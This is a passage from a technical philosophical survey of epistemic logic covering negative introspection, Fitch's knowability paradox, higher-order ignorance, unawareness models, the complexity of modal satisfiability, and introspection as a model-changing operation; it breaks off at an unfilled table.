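Hintikka rejected negative introspection, and this consequence is a good reason to do so. Suppose a woman parks her car in the street, and an hour later someone steals it. She is still sure it is there. If φ is "the car is gone", the formula implies that she knows she does not know that the car is there. But she thinks she does know this, and she could not discover her mistake by reflection, because her memory of parking the car is the same as it would have been without the theft.

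The formula holds for every φ exactly when the accessibility relation is symmetric, and mistakes make the relation asymmetric. If the thief came, the woman cannot rule out that he did not. If he did not come, she knows that the car is there, so she can rule out the theft. Worlds 2 and 3 of the three-world example are related in the same way. The agent looking at the tree is imprecise but never wrong. The tree model is symmetric, so the formula holds there even though negative introspection fails.

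The objection becomes sharper if we add an operator B for belief. Consider these four assumptions, for every φ:

- If the agent knows φ, it believes φ.
- The agent never believes both φ and ¬φ.
- If the agent believes φ, it believes that it knows φ.
- If the agent does not know φ, it knows that it does not know φ.

Suppose the agent believes p but does not know p. Since it believes p, it also believes that it knows p. Since it does not know p, it knows that it does not, and therefore believes that it does not know p. So it believes both Kp and ¬Kp, which the second assumption excludes. The agent therefore knows everything it believes, and if it knows only truths, it has no false beliefs.

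The third assumption is wrong about weak belief, since people can believe that their lottery ticket will lose without believing that they know it. But it is plausible when belief means being sure, and people are sometimes sure of things that are false. It is more natural to give up negative introspection than consistency. Giving up consistency would mean holding that the car owner is sure that she knows where her car is and also sure that she does not, which is a strange description of an ordinary mistake.

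S5 can still be the right logic for an agent that makes no mistakes of this kind, such as Zoe listening for the hen. Some introspection operations can also give negative introspection to an agent that lacks it.

### Truths that nobody can know

An agent can know that it does not know whether p is true. It then also knows that there is a truth it does not know, since either p or ¬p is true. But it cannot know which of the two is the unknown truth. The proof uses a Moore sentence, "p, and the agent does not know p".

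1. Suppose the agent knows p ∧ ¬Kp.
2. Then it knows p, and it knows ¬Kp.
3. Since it knows only truths, ¬Kp is true.
4. So the agent both knows p and does not know p, which is impossible.

This argument uses neither introspection principle, so rejecting them does not avoid its conclusion. A similar result holds for belief, which can be false. If an agent believes p and believes that it does not believe p, positive introspection for belief implies that it also believes that it believes p, so its beliefs are inconsistent.

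This proof is the main step in the theorem of Fitch and Church, which Fitch published in 1963. Some philosophers tie truth to the possibility of verification, and hold that every truth is knowable. Fan (2026), in *Taming Fitch's and Humberstone's Paradoxes*, lists Michael Dummett's anti-realism, logical positivism and Peirce's pragmatism among the views that people have associated with this principle. Let K now mean "someone knows that", and ◇ "it is possible that". The argument is:

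1. Assume that every truth is knowable, so φ → ◇Kφ for every φ.
2. Suppose that p is true and nobody knows it, so p ∧ ¬Kp is true.
3. By the assumption, it is possible that someone knows this, so ◇K(p ∧ ¬Kp).
4. But K(p ∧ ¬Kp) leads to a contradiction, so it is not possible.
5. Therefore no truth is unknown, and p → Kp.

A fairly moderate claim about what people could know thus implies an absurd claim about what they do know.

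The logician Johan van Benthem has proposed reading "knowable" dynamically, so that a truth is knowable if someone could come to know it by learning something, for example from a truthful announcement. The three-world example shows that the principle is false on this reading. The Moore sentence is true at world 2, but announcing it there makes it false, because the agent learns p. Any other announcement that gives the agent knowledge of p also makes the second half of the sentence false, so no announcement can make the sentence known. Introspection can similarly falsify sentences about the agent's own knowledge.

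But after the announcement, the agent knows everything the sentence described, namely that p is true and that it did not know p before. It just cannot know of its ignorance of p while that ignorance lasts.

Other philosophers have tried to save the principle by restricting or weakening it. Dummett applied it only to basic statements, and Neil Tennant only to sentences that someone could know without contradiction. Greg Restall proposed that every truth is equivalent to a conjunction of truths that are each knowable. For example, it may be possible to know p, and possible to know that nobody knows p, but not both at once.

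Fan keeps the principle for all propositions and rejects line 3 of the argument. That line applies the principle to p ∧ ¬Kp, which is legitimate only if this conjunction is itself a proposition that the principle covers. Fan gives a model with three worlds, s, t and u, where p is true at s and t. At s the agent cannot rule out any of the worlds, while at t and u it knows exactly which world it is in. Both t and u are possible relative to s. The only propositions are the sets {s, t}, {u}, {t} and {s, u}. The two that are true at s, {s, t} and {s, u}, are both knowable there, because the agent knows the first at t and the second at u. Yet the agent does not know p at s. The conjunction p ∧ ¬Kp is true only at s, and {s} is not one of the four propositions.

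The restriction needs an independent justification. Fan argues that a proposition must be graspable, meaning that a finite agent can steadily hold it as a candidate for knowledge. People can understand a Moore sentence, but they cannot treat it as something they might know. The restriction also blocks Lloyd Humberstone's paradox that if each truth is known to at least one of two agents, then one of them knows every truth. Otherwise each agent would be ignorant of some truth, and neither would know the conjunction of those two truths. Fan replies that a single agent may be unable to grasp the conjunction.

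This account has two problems. First, Fan assumes that the negation of a graspable proposition is graspable and that only graspable propositions are knowable. If {s} is not graspable, then neither is {t, u}, since {s} is its negation. But {t, u} is the claim that either p is false or the agent knows p, and at u the agent knows this because it knows that p is false. So in Fan's model the agent knows something it supposedly cannot grasp. Second, Fan gives an example of a graspable proposition that is not knowable, about a past event that left no trace. If there are truths of this kind, not every graspable truth is knowable. The model shows how one could consistently hold that every truth is knowable while admitting some ignorance, but it gives no reason to believe that every truth is knowable.

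### Ignorance of ignorance

Moore sentences also limit what an agent can know about its ignorance of its own mind. An agent is ignorant whether p, written Ip, if it knows neither p nor ¬p. It has second-order ignorance, IIp, if it is ignorant whether it is ignorant whether p.

*Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) gives an example, adapted from earlier work, about Sherlock Holmes and Dr Watson. The dog would have barked if a man had broken into the house, and the cat would have howled if a dog had. Watson would draw the right conclusion from either noise, but he does not see that silence means there was no intruder. There are three worlds: a, with a human intruder; b, with a canine intruder; and c, with none. The possibility sets are P(a) = {a}, P(b) = {b} and P(c) = {a, b, c}. The relation is reflexive and transitive, so this is an S4 model.

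Suppose there was no intruder, and let p be "there was a human intruder". Watson is ignorant whether p, but for all he knows he is in state a, where he would not be ignorant whether p. He therefore has second-order ignorance, because he does not know whether he is ignorant. He cannot know that he has this second-order ignorance, since he cannot rule out a, where he would not have it.

Kit Fine proved that this is always so in S4. The proof has three steps.

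1. Second-order ignorance implies ignorance. If the agent is not ignorant whether p, it knows p or knows ¬p. By KK it knows that it knows this, and so knows that it is not ignorant whether p.
2. So an agent with second-order ignorance is ignorant whether p but does not know that it is. In symbols, IIp implies Ip ∧ ¬KIp.
3. Ip ∧ ¬KIp is a Moore sentence, with Ip in place of p, so the agent cannot know it. Therefore it cannot know IIp either, since it would then know what IIp implies.

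It follows that second-order ignorance implies ignorance at every higher order. An agent with second-order ignorance cannot know that it has it, and cannot know that it lacks it, because that would be false. So the agent is ignorant whether it has second-order ignorance, and the same reasoning applies at the next order. In S4 there are only three possibilities: the agent is not ignorant whether p, it is ignorant and knows that it is, or it is ignorant at every order. S5 excludes the third.

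Fine's result is surprising because an agent with KK could in principle list everything it knows. If it also knew that the list was complete, it could look for p and ¬p, find neither, and conclude that it was ignorant whether p. The result therefore implies that an agent with second-order ignorance can never know that its list is complete.

The result is false without KK. In the three-world example, the agent is ignorant whether p only at world 2. At world 1 it knows p but does not know that it knows p, because it cannot rule out world 2. It is therefore ignorant whether it is ignorant whether p. It has the same second-order ignorance at world 2, where it cannot rule out world 3. Worlds 1 and 2 are the only worlds accessible from world 1, so at world 1 the agent knows that it has second-order ignorance, which no S4 agent can know about itself.

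Someone might still have good grounds to assert something they cannot know. The 2021 paper *We don't know we don't know* distinguishes being justified in asserting second-order ignorance from knowing about it, and relates such assertions to the ones scientists make.

### Unawareness

Watson at least has the idea of a human intruder, but people often fail to know something because it has never occurred to them. Dekel and colleagues describe a person who signs a contract for a new house without foreseeing that city regulations forbid the planned driveway. The economist Oliver Hart had made the same oversight with his own home. The person does not know about the prohibition, but it would be absurd to say they know that they do not know about it. Economists care about such cases because unforeseen possibilities may explain why real contracts leave so much out.

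Since the example contradicts negative introspection, economists had hoped to represent unawareness with relational models that are not partitions. In the Watson model at c, Watson does not know that there was a human intruder, does not know that he does not know it, and so on at every level. He seems to be unaware of the possibility, which suggests defining unawareness as a lack of knowledge at every level. Under this definition, Watson is unaware of a human intruder at c and at no other world. But he is not unaware of c, because at every world he knows that he does not know that he is at c. So at c he is unaware of a human intruder and also aware of that unawareness. This does not fit unawareness in people, who can know that there is something they have not thought of but cannot be aware of exactly what it is.

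Dekel and colleagues show that no other definition would work better. They represent a sentence by the set E of worlds where it is true. K(E) is then the set of worlds where the agent knows E, and U(E) is the set of worlds where the agent is unaware of E. They leave U undefined, and require only three axioms:

- Plausibility: an agent unaware of E does not know E, and does not know that it does not know E. In symbols, U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K¬K(E).
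- KU introspection: an agent never knows that it is unaware of E. In symbols, KU(E) = ∅.
- AU introspection: an agent unaware of E is also unaware of being unaware of E. In symbols, U(E) ⊆ UU(E).

Their theorem uses one further property, necessitation, which means that at every world the agent knows whatever is true at all worlds (K(W) = W). A model with all four properties contains no unawareness.

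1. Suppose that at some world the agent is unaware of E. By AU introspection, it is unaware of being unaware of E.
2. By plausibility, it does not know that it does not know that it is unaware of E.
3. By KU introspection, the agent does not know at any world that it is unaware of E. So "the agent does not know that it is unaware of E" is true at all worlds.
4. By necessitation, the agent knows this sentence, which contradicts line 2.

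Every relational model satisfies necessitation, because whatever is true at all worlds is true throughout P(w). The theorem therefore applies to every relational model, whatever its accessibility relation.

Dropping necessitation alone does not help much, because relational models also satisfy monotonicity, which means that an agent that knows E knows everything E implies. The first three lines of the proof show that an agent unaware of even one thing does not know W, the set of all worlds. But every E implies W, so by monotonicity the agent knows nothing. For example, someone unaware of the driveway regulations would not know their own name. Dekel and colleagues give a model with more sensible unawareness that satisfies neither necessitation nor monotonicity, but in it the agent can be aware of a sentence without knowing that the sentence implies itself. If we rule that out, an agent unaware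 of even one thing is unaware of everything and again knows nothing.

The conflict comes mainly from AU introspection. Suppose we define "the agent is unaware of E" to mean that it does not know E and does not know that it does not know E. This is a Moore sentence, with "the agent does not know E" in place of p. If the agent knows only truths, it can never know this sentence, so KU introspection holds automatically. But in a relational model the agent knows that it can never know this sentence, and AU introspection rules out such knowledge about the agent's own unawareness.

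How damaging the theorem is depends on what K means. If K stands for implicit knowledge, it includes every sentence that is true at all worlds, so it is unsurprising that Watson "knows" such a sentence about his unawareness. On this reading, AU introspection is not very plausible. If K stands for knowledge that the agent could use, AU introspection is much more plausible, but necessitation is not plausible, because someone who has never thought of the regulations does not know any sentence about them, however trivial. Artemov's doubt about the truth condition for K applies here too.

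*Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, an extended abstract of 2016, denies that Dekel and colleagues establish their general claim. It distinguishes three notions of awareness and concludes that standard models may be inadequate for one of them, but that there is no reason to think they are inadequate for the other two. Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, argues that it is wrong to use necessitation against these models, since an agent with real unawareness already violates it, and proposes a revised version. This defence may work for models that begin with a function K on sets of worlds, but it cannot work for relational models, because necessitation always holds in them.

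Dekel and colleagues attribute the problem to using the same worlds to describe how things might be from both the modeller's point of view and the agent's. If the agent is unaware of something, its own descriptions should leave it out. They suggest adding subjective worlds, where some sentences are neither true nor false, and give an example in which versions of their axioms hold alongside unawareness. *Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) develops a generalised model for several agents that satisfies all the conditions on unawareness that economists had proposed by then.

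Awareness logic keeps ordinary worlds and adds, for each world, a set of basic statements of which the agent is aware. Under its original definition, an agent explicitly knows whatever she implicitly knows and is aware of. Kubono and Tojo (2025), in *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability*, argue that this definition gives the agent too much knowledge. In their example, an exam asks a student whether a certain angle is 30 degrees. She has learned the theorem about exterior angles needed for the proof, but it does not come to mind. Her implicit knowledge implies that the angle is 30 degrees, and she is aware of this claim because the question mentions it. Under the original definition, she therefore explicitly knows the answer, although she has no way to work it out. Kubono and Tojo instead require what an agent explicitly knows to be true in a wider range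 of worlds, including worlds that differ from the original ones only in statements of which she is unaware.

Their models are partition models, so implicit knowledge satisfies negative introspection. The student implicitly knows that she is not aware of the theorem, but she does not know this explicitly if being aware of a sentence requires being aware of the statements it contains. Negative introspection is therefore compatible with unawareness if it applies only to the information an agent has.

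### Knowing that one does not know everything

*Knowing that you do not know everything* (Rathke, 2026) argues that a rational agent cannot know whether it knows everything. If so, an agent that has overlooked something cannot know even that it has, let alone exactly what. The argument assumes truth (K(E) ⊆ E) and monotonicity. It does not assume necessitation, so K(W) may be smaller than W, and Rathke interprets ¬K(W) as the event that the agent does not know everything.

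The main theorem is K¬K(W) = ∅. By truth, K¬K(W) is a subset of ¬K(W). Since ¬K(W) is a subset of W, K¬K(W) is also a subset of K(W) by monotonicity. No world is in both K(W) and ¬K(W), so K¬K(W) is empty.

Necessitation, K(W) = W, holds in every relational model, whatever the accessibility relation. Rathke connects its failure with a relation that is not reflexive, but reflexivity is needed for the truth axiom, not for necessitation. The theorem therefore has no interesting application to relational models, because in them the agent has no ignorance of this kind to know about.

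The theorem is also weaker than the paper's title suggests. By monotonicity, an agent that knows anything knows W. So ¬K(W) contains exactly the worlds where the agent knows nothing, and the theorem shows only that an agent cannot know that it knows nothing, since it would then know at least that. But people can easily know, in the ordinary sense, that they do not know everything. For example, Zoe knows that she does not know whether there is a dog in the yard, so she knows that there is some truth she does not know.

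Rathke also considers an agent that learns E at time 1. Let K₀ and K₁ be its knowledge at times 0 and 1. If E contains no world in K₀(W), it is a subset of ¬K₀(W), so by monotonicity an agent that knows E at time 1 also knows ¬K₀(W), that it did not know everything before. It still cannot know ¬K₁(W), that it does not know everything now. The agent may have learned the last thing it was missing, or there may be more, and in Rathke's view it cannot tell which.

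The condition on E requires more than that the agent did not know E at time 0. In a relational model, K₀(W) contains every world, so no possible E meets the condition, however much the agent learns. Public announcements represent knowledge of past ignorance more simply. After someone announces the Moore sentence at world 2, the agent knows that it previously did not know p, and necessitation holds throughout.

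### The effect on computation

Negative introspection requires a lot of reasoning. Suppose an agent knows certain axioms and exactly what follows from them. If a sentence does not follow, the agent does not know it, and by negative introspection it knows that it does not know it. The agent can therefore tell whether any given sentence follows from the axioms. Church and Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can do this for sentences of first-order logic, which includes "all" and "some".

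Negative introspection does, however, make things easier for someone reasoning about the agent in the simple language of these models. The satisfiability problem is to decide whether a given formula is true at some world of some model of the relevant kind, and its difficulty depends on the logic. A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. It is in PSPACE if a computer can solve it with memory that grows only polynomially. The hardest problems in these classes are called NP-complete and PSPACE-complete, respectively. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones, but nobody has proved it.

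Richard Ladner showed in 1977 that satisfiability is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in PSPACE, for every logic between K and S4. The logic K puts no conditions on the accessibility relation. For S5, he showed that satisfiability is only NP-complete. Halpern and Rêgo (2018), in *Characterizing the NP-PSPACE Gap in the Satisfiability Problem for Modal Logic*, attribute the difference to negative introspection. For logics with any combination of truth, positive introspection and negative introspection, satisfiability is NP-complete if negative introspection is included and PSPACE-complete otherwise. They also state, more generally, that adding negative introspection to any logic between K and S4 makes satisfiability NP-complete.

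A model with a Euclidean relation never needs many worlds. Suppose a formula is true at a world s in such a model. For each part of the formula of the form Kψ that is false at s, keep one accessible world where ψ is false. Because the relation is Euclidean, all the worlds accessible from s have the same possibility set, so the worlds we keep can also account for any K inside another K. If the agent knows something at s without knowing that it knows it, we may need one more world, two steps away. Halpern and Rêgo show that we never need more worlds than the length of the formula, so a computer can check a proposed model quickly. Without negative introspection, each accessible world can have its own possibility set, so each K inside another K may require new worlds, and a short formula can require exponentially many.

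Moshe Vardi showed in 1989 that satisfiability also becomes NP-complete if we drop the principle that an agent that knows p and knows q knows their conjunction. Negative introspection makes the problem easier only for a single agent, because with two or more agents satisfiability is PSPACE-complete even if they all have negative introspection, according to *Complexity through Translations for Modal Logic with Recursion* (2022). Each agent has the same possibility set at every world it cannot rule out, but the other agents' possibility sets can vary among those worlds. Statements about what one agent knows about another's knowledge can therefore require new worlds at each level of nesting.

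## What happens when an agent is made introspective about everything at once?

An agent that does not know whether it knows p might find out by thinking about it. Fervari and Velázquez-Quesada therefore treat introspection as an event that changes what an agent knows, rather than as a property it has or lacks. Their 2019 article extends their 2017 workshop paper and takes its approach from work on logical omniscience. In that work, agents come to know the consequences of their knowledge through steps of inference and growing awareness.

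Their operations change only R, so the simplest idea is to make R transitive for positive introspection and Euclidean for negative introspection. Either adding or deleting links can do this, but the two methods leave the agent with very different knowledge.

### Adding links to make the relation transitive

The general positive introspection operation replaces R with its transitive closure, the smallest transitive relation that contains R. The closure links w to v whenever one can get from w to v in one or more steps along R. The operation has no precondition, so the agent can perform it in any situation.

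In the three-world example, the operation adds a single link, from world 1 to world 3. P(1) becomes {1, 2, 3}, while P(2) and P(3) stay the same. The agent at world 1 now has positive introspection for every sentence. But p is false at world 3, so the operation removes the failure of introspection about p by making the agent no longer know p.

A plain fact is a true sentence that does not mention the agent's knowledge. After the operation, an agent knows a plain fact if and only if it previously knew that fact, knew that it knew it, and so on at every order. If Williamson is right about margins for error, few people have much knowledge of this kind. In the tree model, steps of at most five inches connect every height to every other, so an agent that performed the operation while looking at a 50-inch tree would lose all knowledge of the tree's height.

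Fervari and Velázquez-Quesada describe this as a "pessimist" perspective on failures of positive introspection. The agent at world 1 has not missed a step of reflection. It has overlooked a possibility, because it considers world 2 possible, and at world 2 it would consider world 3 possible. What it has to realise is that whatever is possibly possible is possible. With M for "for all the agent knows", and [+] for "after the operation", they express this as

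MMφ → [+]Mφ.

They claim, without restricting φ, that this formula is valid, but it can fail when φ is about the agent's knowledge. For example, let φ be Kp. At world 1 the agent knows p and cannot rule out world 1, so MMKp is true there. After the operation, Kp is false at all three worlds, so MKp is false. The formula holds when φ does not mention knowledge, which is the case that matters for their interpretation.

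They also ask whether K should be read as "knows" when R is not transitive. One could leave R unchanged and say that an agent knows φ only if φ is true at every world reachable from its current one in any number of steps. On this definition, the agent at world 1 never knew p.

This describes some people reasonably well. Suppose a detective has ruled out the cook because he was at the market. She admits that the market may have closed early, and that she would not have ruled him out if she had known it had. When she puts these thoughts together, she should withdraw her claim to know that he is innocent. This interpretation is much less plausible for the tree. An observer of a 50-inch tree can rule out a height of 40 inches. It could not have done so if the tree had been 45 inches tall, but the tree is not 45 inches tall. Anyone who thinks the observer has overlooked a possibility must conclude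 that people learn nothing about the height of a tree by looking at it.

### Describing the change

It would be useful to predict, from the original model alone, what the agent will know after the operation. The basic language of epistemic logic, whose only modal operator is K, can express the facts needed to do this for public announcements but not for the transitive closure. Whether the agent will still know p after the closure depends on every world it can reach in any number of steps, while a formula with K's nested n deep depends only on worlds at most n steps away.

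Fervari and Velázquez-Quesada therefore add an operator for the transitive closure, written K* here. K*φ is true at w when φ is true at every world one or more steps from w. The basic language cannot express K*. The infinite set containing ¬K*p together with Kp, KKp, KKKp and so on cannot be true at any world, but every finite part of it can, because the nearest world where p is false may be more steps away than the formulas in that part reach. In the basic language, if every finite part of a set of formulas can be true at some world, so can the whole set.

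With K* in the language, two rules cover the important cases:

- [+]p ↔ p, for any basic statement p;
- [+]Kφ ↔ K*[+]φ.

Under the first rule, the operation does not change basic facts. Under the second, the agent knows afterwards exactly what will then be true at all the worlds it can now reach. Together they imply that [+]Kp is equivalent to K*p. Similarly, [+]KKp is equivalent to K*K*p, which follows from K*p because any world reachable from a reachable world is itself reachable. So if the agent still knows p after the operation, it also knows that it knows p.

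The operator K* expresses common knowledge in a group of one, because a group's common knowledge corresponds to the transitive closure of the union of its members' accessibility relations.

### Adding links to make the relation Euclidean

The general negative introspection operation replaces R by its Euclidean closure, the smallest Euclidean relation that contains R. The closure adds a link from w to v if one can get from w to v by going back along one link, then along any number of links in either direction, and finally forward along one link. If R is reflexive, so that the agent knows only truths, the operation links any two worlds connected by a chain of links, whatever their directions. The result is a partition model, so the agent gains positive introspection as well.

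The operation works as intended for ignorance of plain facts. Suppose the agent at w does not know γ, where γ is a sentence that does not contain K.

1. Some world u in P(w) is one where γ is false.
2. The operation removes no links and changes no basic facts, so u is still accessible from w and γ is still false there. The agent still does not know γ.
3. Take any world v that is now accessible from w. Since the new relation is Euclidean, u is accessible from v, so the agent does not know γ at v.
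4. This is true of every such v, so at w the agent knows that it does not know γ.

The proof works because the operation only adds links. Ignorance of γ requires an accessible world where γ is false, and adding links cannot remove that world. An agent knows γ only if no such world is accessible, so adding links can destroy that knowledge. The negative operation therefore preserves ignorance of plain facts, while the positive operation may not preserve knowledge of them.

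But the negative operation can also destroy knowledge. In the three-world example, it links every world to every other, so each possibility set becomes {1, 2, 3}. The agent no longer knows p at world 1 or ¬p at world 3. Before the operation, negative introspection failed for ¬p at world 2. The agent at world 2 now knows that it does not know ¬p, but only because the agent at world 3 has lost its knowledge of ¬p. Fervari and Velázquez-Quesada acknowledge that the operation may not match our intuitive idea of introspection.

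The operation also does not always give the agent knowledge of its ignorance about its own mind. Let φ be the sentence "the agent does not know ¬p". At world 2 the agent initially does not know φ. After the operation it knows φ, so it cannot know that it does not know φ. The operation has removed the ignorance that the agent was supposed to discover, which cannot happen if the operation never makes φ true where it was false. Announcing a Moore sentence has a similar effect.

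Predicting the effects of the negative operation requires an even richer language, with an operator for the worlds from which the current world is accessible, because the Euclidean closure follows links backwards. Fervari and Velázquez-Quesada note that formulas with this operator may have no natural reading in terms of knowledge. They can still translate every formula about either operation into one without that operation, and a computer can decide whether the translated formula is satisfiable.

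### Drawing conclusions from one's own knowledge

In *Group Knowledge and Individual Introspection*, Crescenzi (2024) models introspection as inference. A revision operator takes everything an agent would know at each world and adds what the agent could infer from this. As in the discussion of unawareness, K(E) is the set of worlds where the agent knows E. The agent knows only truths.

Under the positive introspection operator, if E is exactly the set of worlds where the agent knows some F (E = K(F)), the agent comes to know E at every world in E. Otherwise, its knowledge of E stays the same. In the three-world example, the agent knows p only at world 1, so once it knows that it knows p, it can infer that it is at world 1.

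With this operator alone, the agent at world 1 knows that it is at world 1, but not the weaker claim that it is at world 1 or world 3. No accessibility relation can represent such knowledge, because agents in relational models are logically omniscient. Crescenzi therefore introduces a second operator, the distributive closure, which adds whatever follows from what the agent already knows.

If the agent applies the positive operator and then the distributive closure, a relation again represents the result. It is the left trace of R, defined by this rule:

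v is accessible from w exactly when P(v) is a subset of P(w).

Neither P(2) = {2, 3} nor P(3) = {3} is a subset of P(1) = {1, 2}, so the new P(1) is {1}. At world 1, the agent still knows p, and now it also knows that it knows p.

The full introspection operator also covers inferences from ignorance. If E is the set of worlds where the agent does not know a given F, the agent comes to know E at every world in E. With the distributive closure, this makes v accessible from w exactly when P(v) = P(w). All three possibility sets in the example are different, so the agent always works out which world it is in. At world 2 it can reason: "If p were false, I would know it. I do not know that p is false, so p is true."

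| Operation | P(1) | P(2) | P(3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (original model) | {1, 2} | {2, 3} | {3} |
| transitive closure | {1, 2, 3} | {2, 3} | {3} |
| Euclidean closure | {1, 2, 3} | {1, 2, 3} | {1, 2, 3} |
| positive inference | {1} | {2, 3} | {3} |
| full inference | {1} | {2} | {3} |

Inference of this kind never loses knowledge. Since the original relation is reflexive, v is in P(v). If P(v) is a subset of P(w), then v is also in P(w), so the new relation contains only links that were already there. Knowledge here means knowledge of a set of worlds. At world 2 the agent originally knew the sentence "I do not know p", which full inference makes false. It still knows that it is in one of the worlds where it originally did not know p.

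These operators assume a lot of self-knowledge. To infer that it is at world 1, the agent must use the fact that it knows p, but in the original model it does not know that it knows p. The inference works only if the agent knows both the full list of its possibility sets and which one is current, as Liu's argument against S4 agents assumes. In the tree model, an agent looking at a 50-inch tree can work out the tree's exact height by positive inference alone, because no other height has a possibility set contained in P(50). Magoo reached the same implausible result by reflecting on his margin for error.

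### A case with two states

Crescenzi adapts a simpler, two-state example from the economist John Geanakoplos. In state 1 Bob knows that he is in state 1, and in state 2 he cannot tell which state he is in, so P(1) = {1} and P(2) = {1, 2}. The relation is already reflexive and transitive, so Bob lacks only negative introspection, and neither the transitive closure nor positive inference changes anything.

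With full inference, Bob can reason in state 2 that he would know if he were in state 1, and that he must therefore be in state 2. His possibility sets become {1} and {2}, so he always knows which state he is in. The Euclidean closure instead adds a link from state 1 to state 2, so both sets become {1, 2} and Bob never knows which state he is in. Both results are partition models, so Bob has full positive and negative introspection either way.

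Crescenzi uses the example to show what people can learn by sharing their knowledge. Carol reasons perfectly but never has any information about the state. The standard representation of what she and Bob know together keeps only the possibilities that neither can rule out. In state 2 this leaves both states possible, which suggests that talking would not help. But if Bob tells Carol everything he knows, she can draw the conclusion he missed and tell him that they are in state 2.

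### The order of inferences

The distributive closure and the introspection operators do not commute, so the result can depend on the order in which an agent applies them, even when there is only one agent. In the three-world example, the agent's initial knowledge is closed under logical consequence, so applying the distributive closure first changes nothing. If the agent then applies the positive operator and stops, the gap described above remains, whereas in the reverse order the distributive closure fills it. The difference disappears if the agent keeps applying both until it has nothing left to infer.

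When a listener pools several people's knowledge, the result can depend on whether the listener reflects on what each person knows before or after combining it. Crescenzi gives an example with four states and three people. In state 3, the first person's possibility set is {3, 4}, and in state 4 it is {1, 3, 4}. The other two have the set {2, 3, 4} in both states. A listener who combines this information first is left with {3, 4} in either state and cannot tell the two states apart, even with further reflection. But a listener who first reflects on what each person knows will notice that the first person can rule out state 1 in state 3 but not in state 4, and can therefore tell which of the two is the actual state. Combining the information first removes this difference, because the other two people rule out state 1 in both states.

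A revision type specifies which operators an agent uses and in what order. Crescenzi finds seven: one for agents that only draw logical consequences, three for agents that also use positive introspection, and three for agents that use full introspection. An introspective agent can pool everyone's knowledge and introspect before drawing consequences, pool it and draw consequences before introspecting, or introspect on each person's knowledge before pooling it. Two equally introspective people can therefore hear the same reports and end up with different knowledge. If everyone's initial relation is an equivalence relation, all seven types give the same result. If there is only one person's knowledge to revise, the seven types give only three different results: the original relation, the left trace, and the relation that links worlds with equal possibility sets.

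### What the relation leaves open

In the three-world example, each of three operations makes R transitive. The transitive closure adds the missing link from 1 to 3, positive inference deletes the link from 1 to 2, and Fervari and Velázquez-Quesada's operation for introspection on the single proposition p deletes the link from 2 to 3. R provides no basis for choosing among them.

The two-state relation fits quite different situations. In the Watson example without the canine intruder, state 1 is a break-in and state 2 is no break-in. Watson can easily tell whether he heard a bark, so if he didn't, reflection should lead him to conclude that nobody broke in, as full inference predicts. Under the Euclidean closure, he would doubt that there was an intruder even when the dog barks.

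Now suppose that people who are awake know that they are awake, while people who are dreaming cannot tell. The relation is the same, with waking as state 1 and dreaming as state 2. But dreamers do not usually infer that they are dreaming from not knowing that they are awake, because they do not notice that they lack this knowledge. Sceptics argue that since a dreamer cannot tell, someone who is awake cannot tell either, and the Euclidean closure represents accepting their argument. Most people would reject both results and say that reflection changes neither what the dreamer knows nor what the waking person knows. The accessibility relation does not determine whether an agent can tell what it currently knows, and predicting what introspection would do requires that information.

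## What happens when an agent introspects on a single proposition?

Someone who wonders whether they know a friend's birthday can think about it and realise that they do. This doesn't tell them what else they know or make them forget the date. Making the whole accessibility relation transitive models this poorly, because it can destroy the knowledge the agent was trying to notice. Fervari and Velázquez-Quesada therefore also define operations for introspecting on one proposition at a time.

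### Deleting links

For any sentence χ, the positive operation deletes every link from a world where χ is true to a world where χ is false, and keeps all other links. Its precondition is Kχ, so an agent can introspect on χ this way only if it knows χ.

In the three-world example, only the link from 2 to 3 leads from a world where p is true to one where p is false. The operation for p deletes this link, so P(2) becomes {2}, while P(1) and P(3) stay the same. At world 1 the agent still knows p and now also knows that it knows p, because p is true throughout P(1) and P(2).

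The act never changes which plain facts the agent knows. If the agent knows χ at w, every link from w leads to a χ-world. The operation deletes no links to χ-worlds, so P(w) stays the same. By contrast, the transitive closure can remove knowledge of plain facts, and positive inference can add to it.

Suppose the operation preserves χ, meaning that χ stays true wherever it was true before. An agent that performs the act at w then knows χ, knows that it knows χ, and so on at every order.

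1. Since the agent knows χ at w, every world one step from w is a χ-world. The operation adds no links, so no other worlds are one step away afterwards.
2. Suppose that every world n steps from w along the remaining links was a χ-world before the operation. No remaining link leads from a χ-world to a world where χ was false, so every world n + 1 steps away was a χ-world too.
3. Therefore χ was true at every world that is still reachable from w in one or more steps. Since the operation preserves χ, it is still true at all of them.
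4. Putting n K's in front of χ gives a sentence that is true at w if χ is true at every world n steps away. All these sentences are therefore true at w.

All plain facts satisfy the condition, because deleting links does not change them. Sentences such as Kp and KKp also satisfy it, because deleting links cannot make an agent lose knowledge of a plain fact. Sentences that express the agent's ignorance of something might not satisfy it.

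In the tree model, a person looking at a 50-inch tree knows that it is at least 45 inches tall, but does not know that they know this. The operation for this proposition deletes all links from heights of 45 inches or more to heights below 45. Afterwards the person knows at every order that the tree is at least 45 inches tall. They also know that it is at most 55 inches tall, but still do not know that they know this, because the operation did not concern the upper limit.

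Fervari and Velázquez-Quesada describe this as a more "optimistic" view of failures of positive introspection than the one behind the transitive closure. On this view, the agent knows χ but has not noticed that it does, so it only needs to reflect further.

The operation causes a problem at other worlds. At world 2 the agent does not know p before the operation but does afterwards. It could not have introspected on p there, because the precondition Kp is false at world 2, and nothing else happens there that could give it this knowledge. (The agent at world 1 cannot rule out world 2, so it also cannot tell whether the precondition is true.) The tree model has the same problem. After the operation, an observer of a 45-inch tree could rule out a height of 44 inches, which violates the margin premise. Reflecting on a 50-inch tree should not affect how well one would have seen a shorter one.

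Positive inference avoids this problem by removing world 2 from P(1) instead, but this gives the agent at world 1 new information about the world. For the agent at world 1 to keep knowing p and also know that it knows p, either world 2 must become inaccessible from world 1 or the agent must know p at world 2. Neither change is easy to justify as the result of reflection alone. Fervari and Velázquez-Quesada describe the deletion as only a change to a model, with effects similar to those of a step of introspection.

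### When introspection destroys what the agent knew

The proof above assumed that the operation preserves χ. Suppose instead that χ is p ∧ MM¬p, where M means "for all the agent knows". Since MM¬p is equivalent to ¬KKp, χ means "p, but I don't know that I know p". In the three-world example, the agent knows χ at world 1.

| World | P(w) before | χ before | P(w) after | χ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
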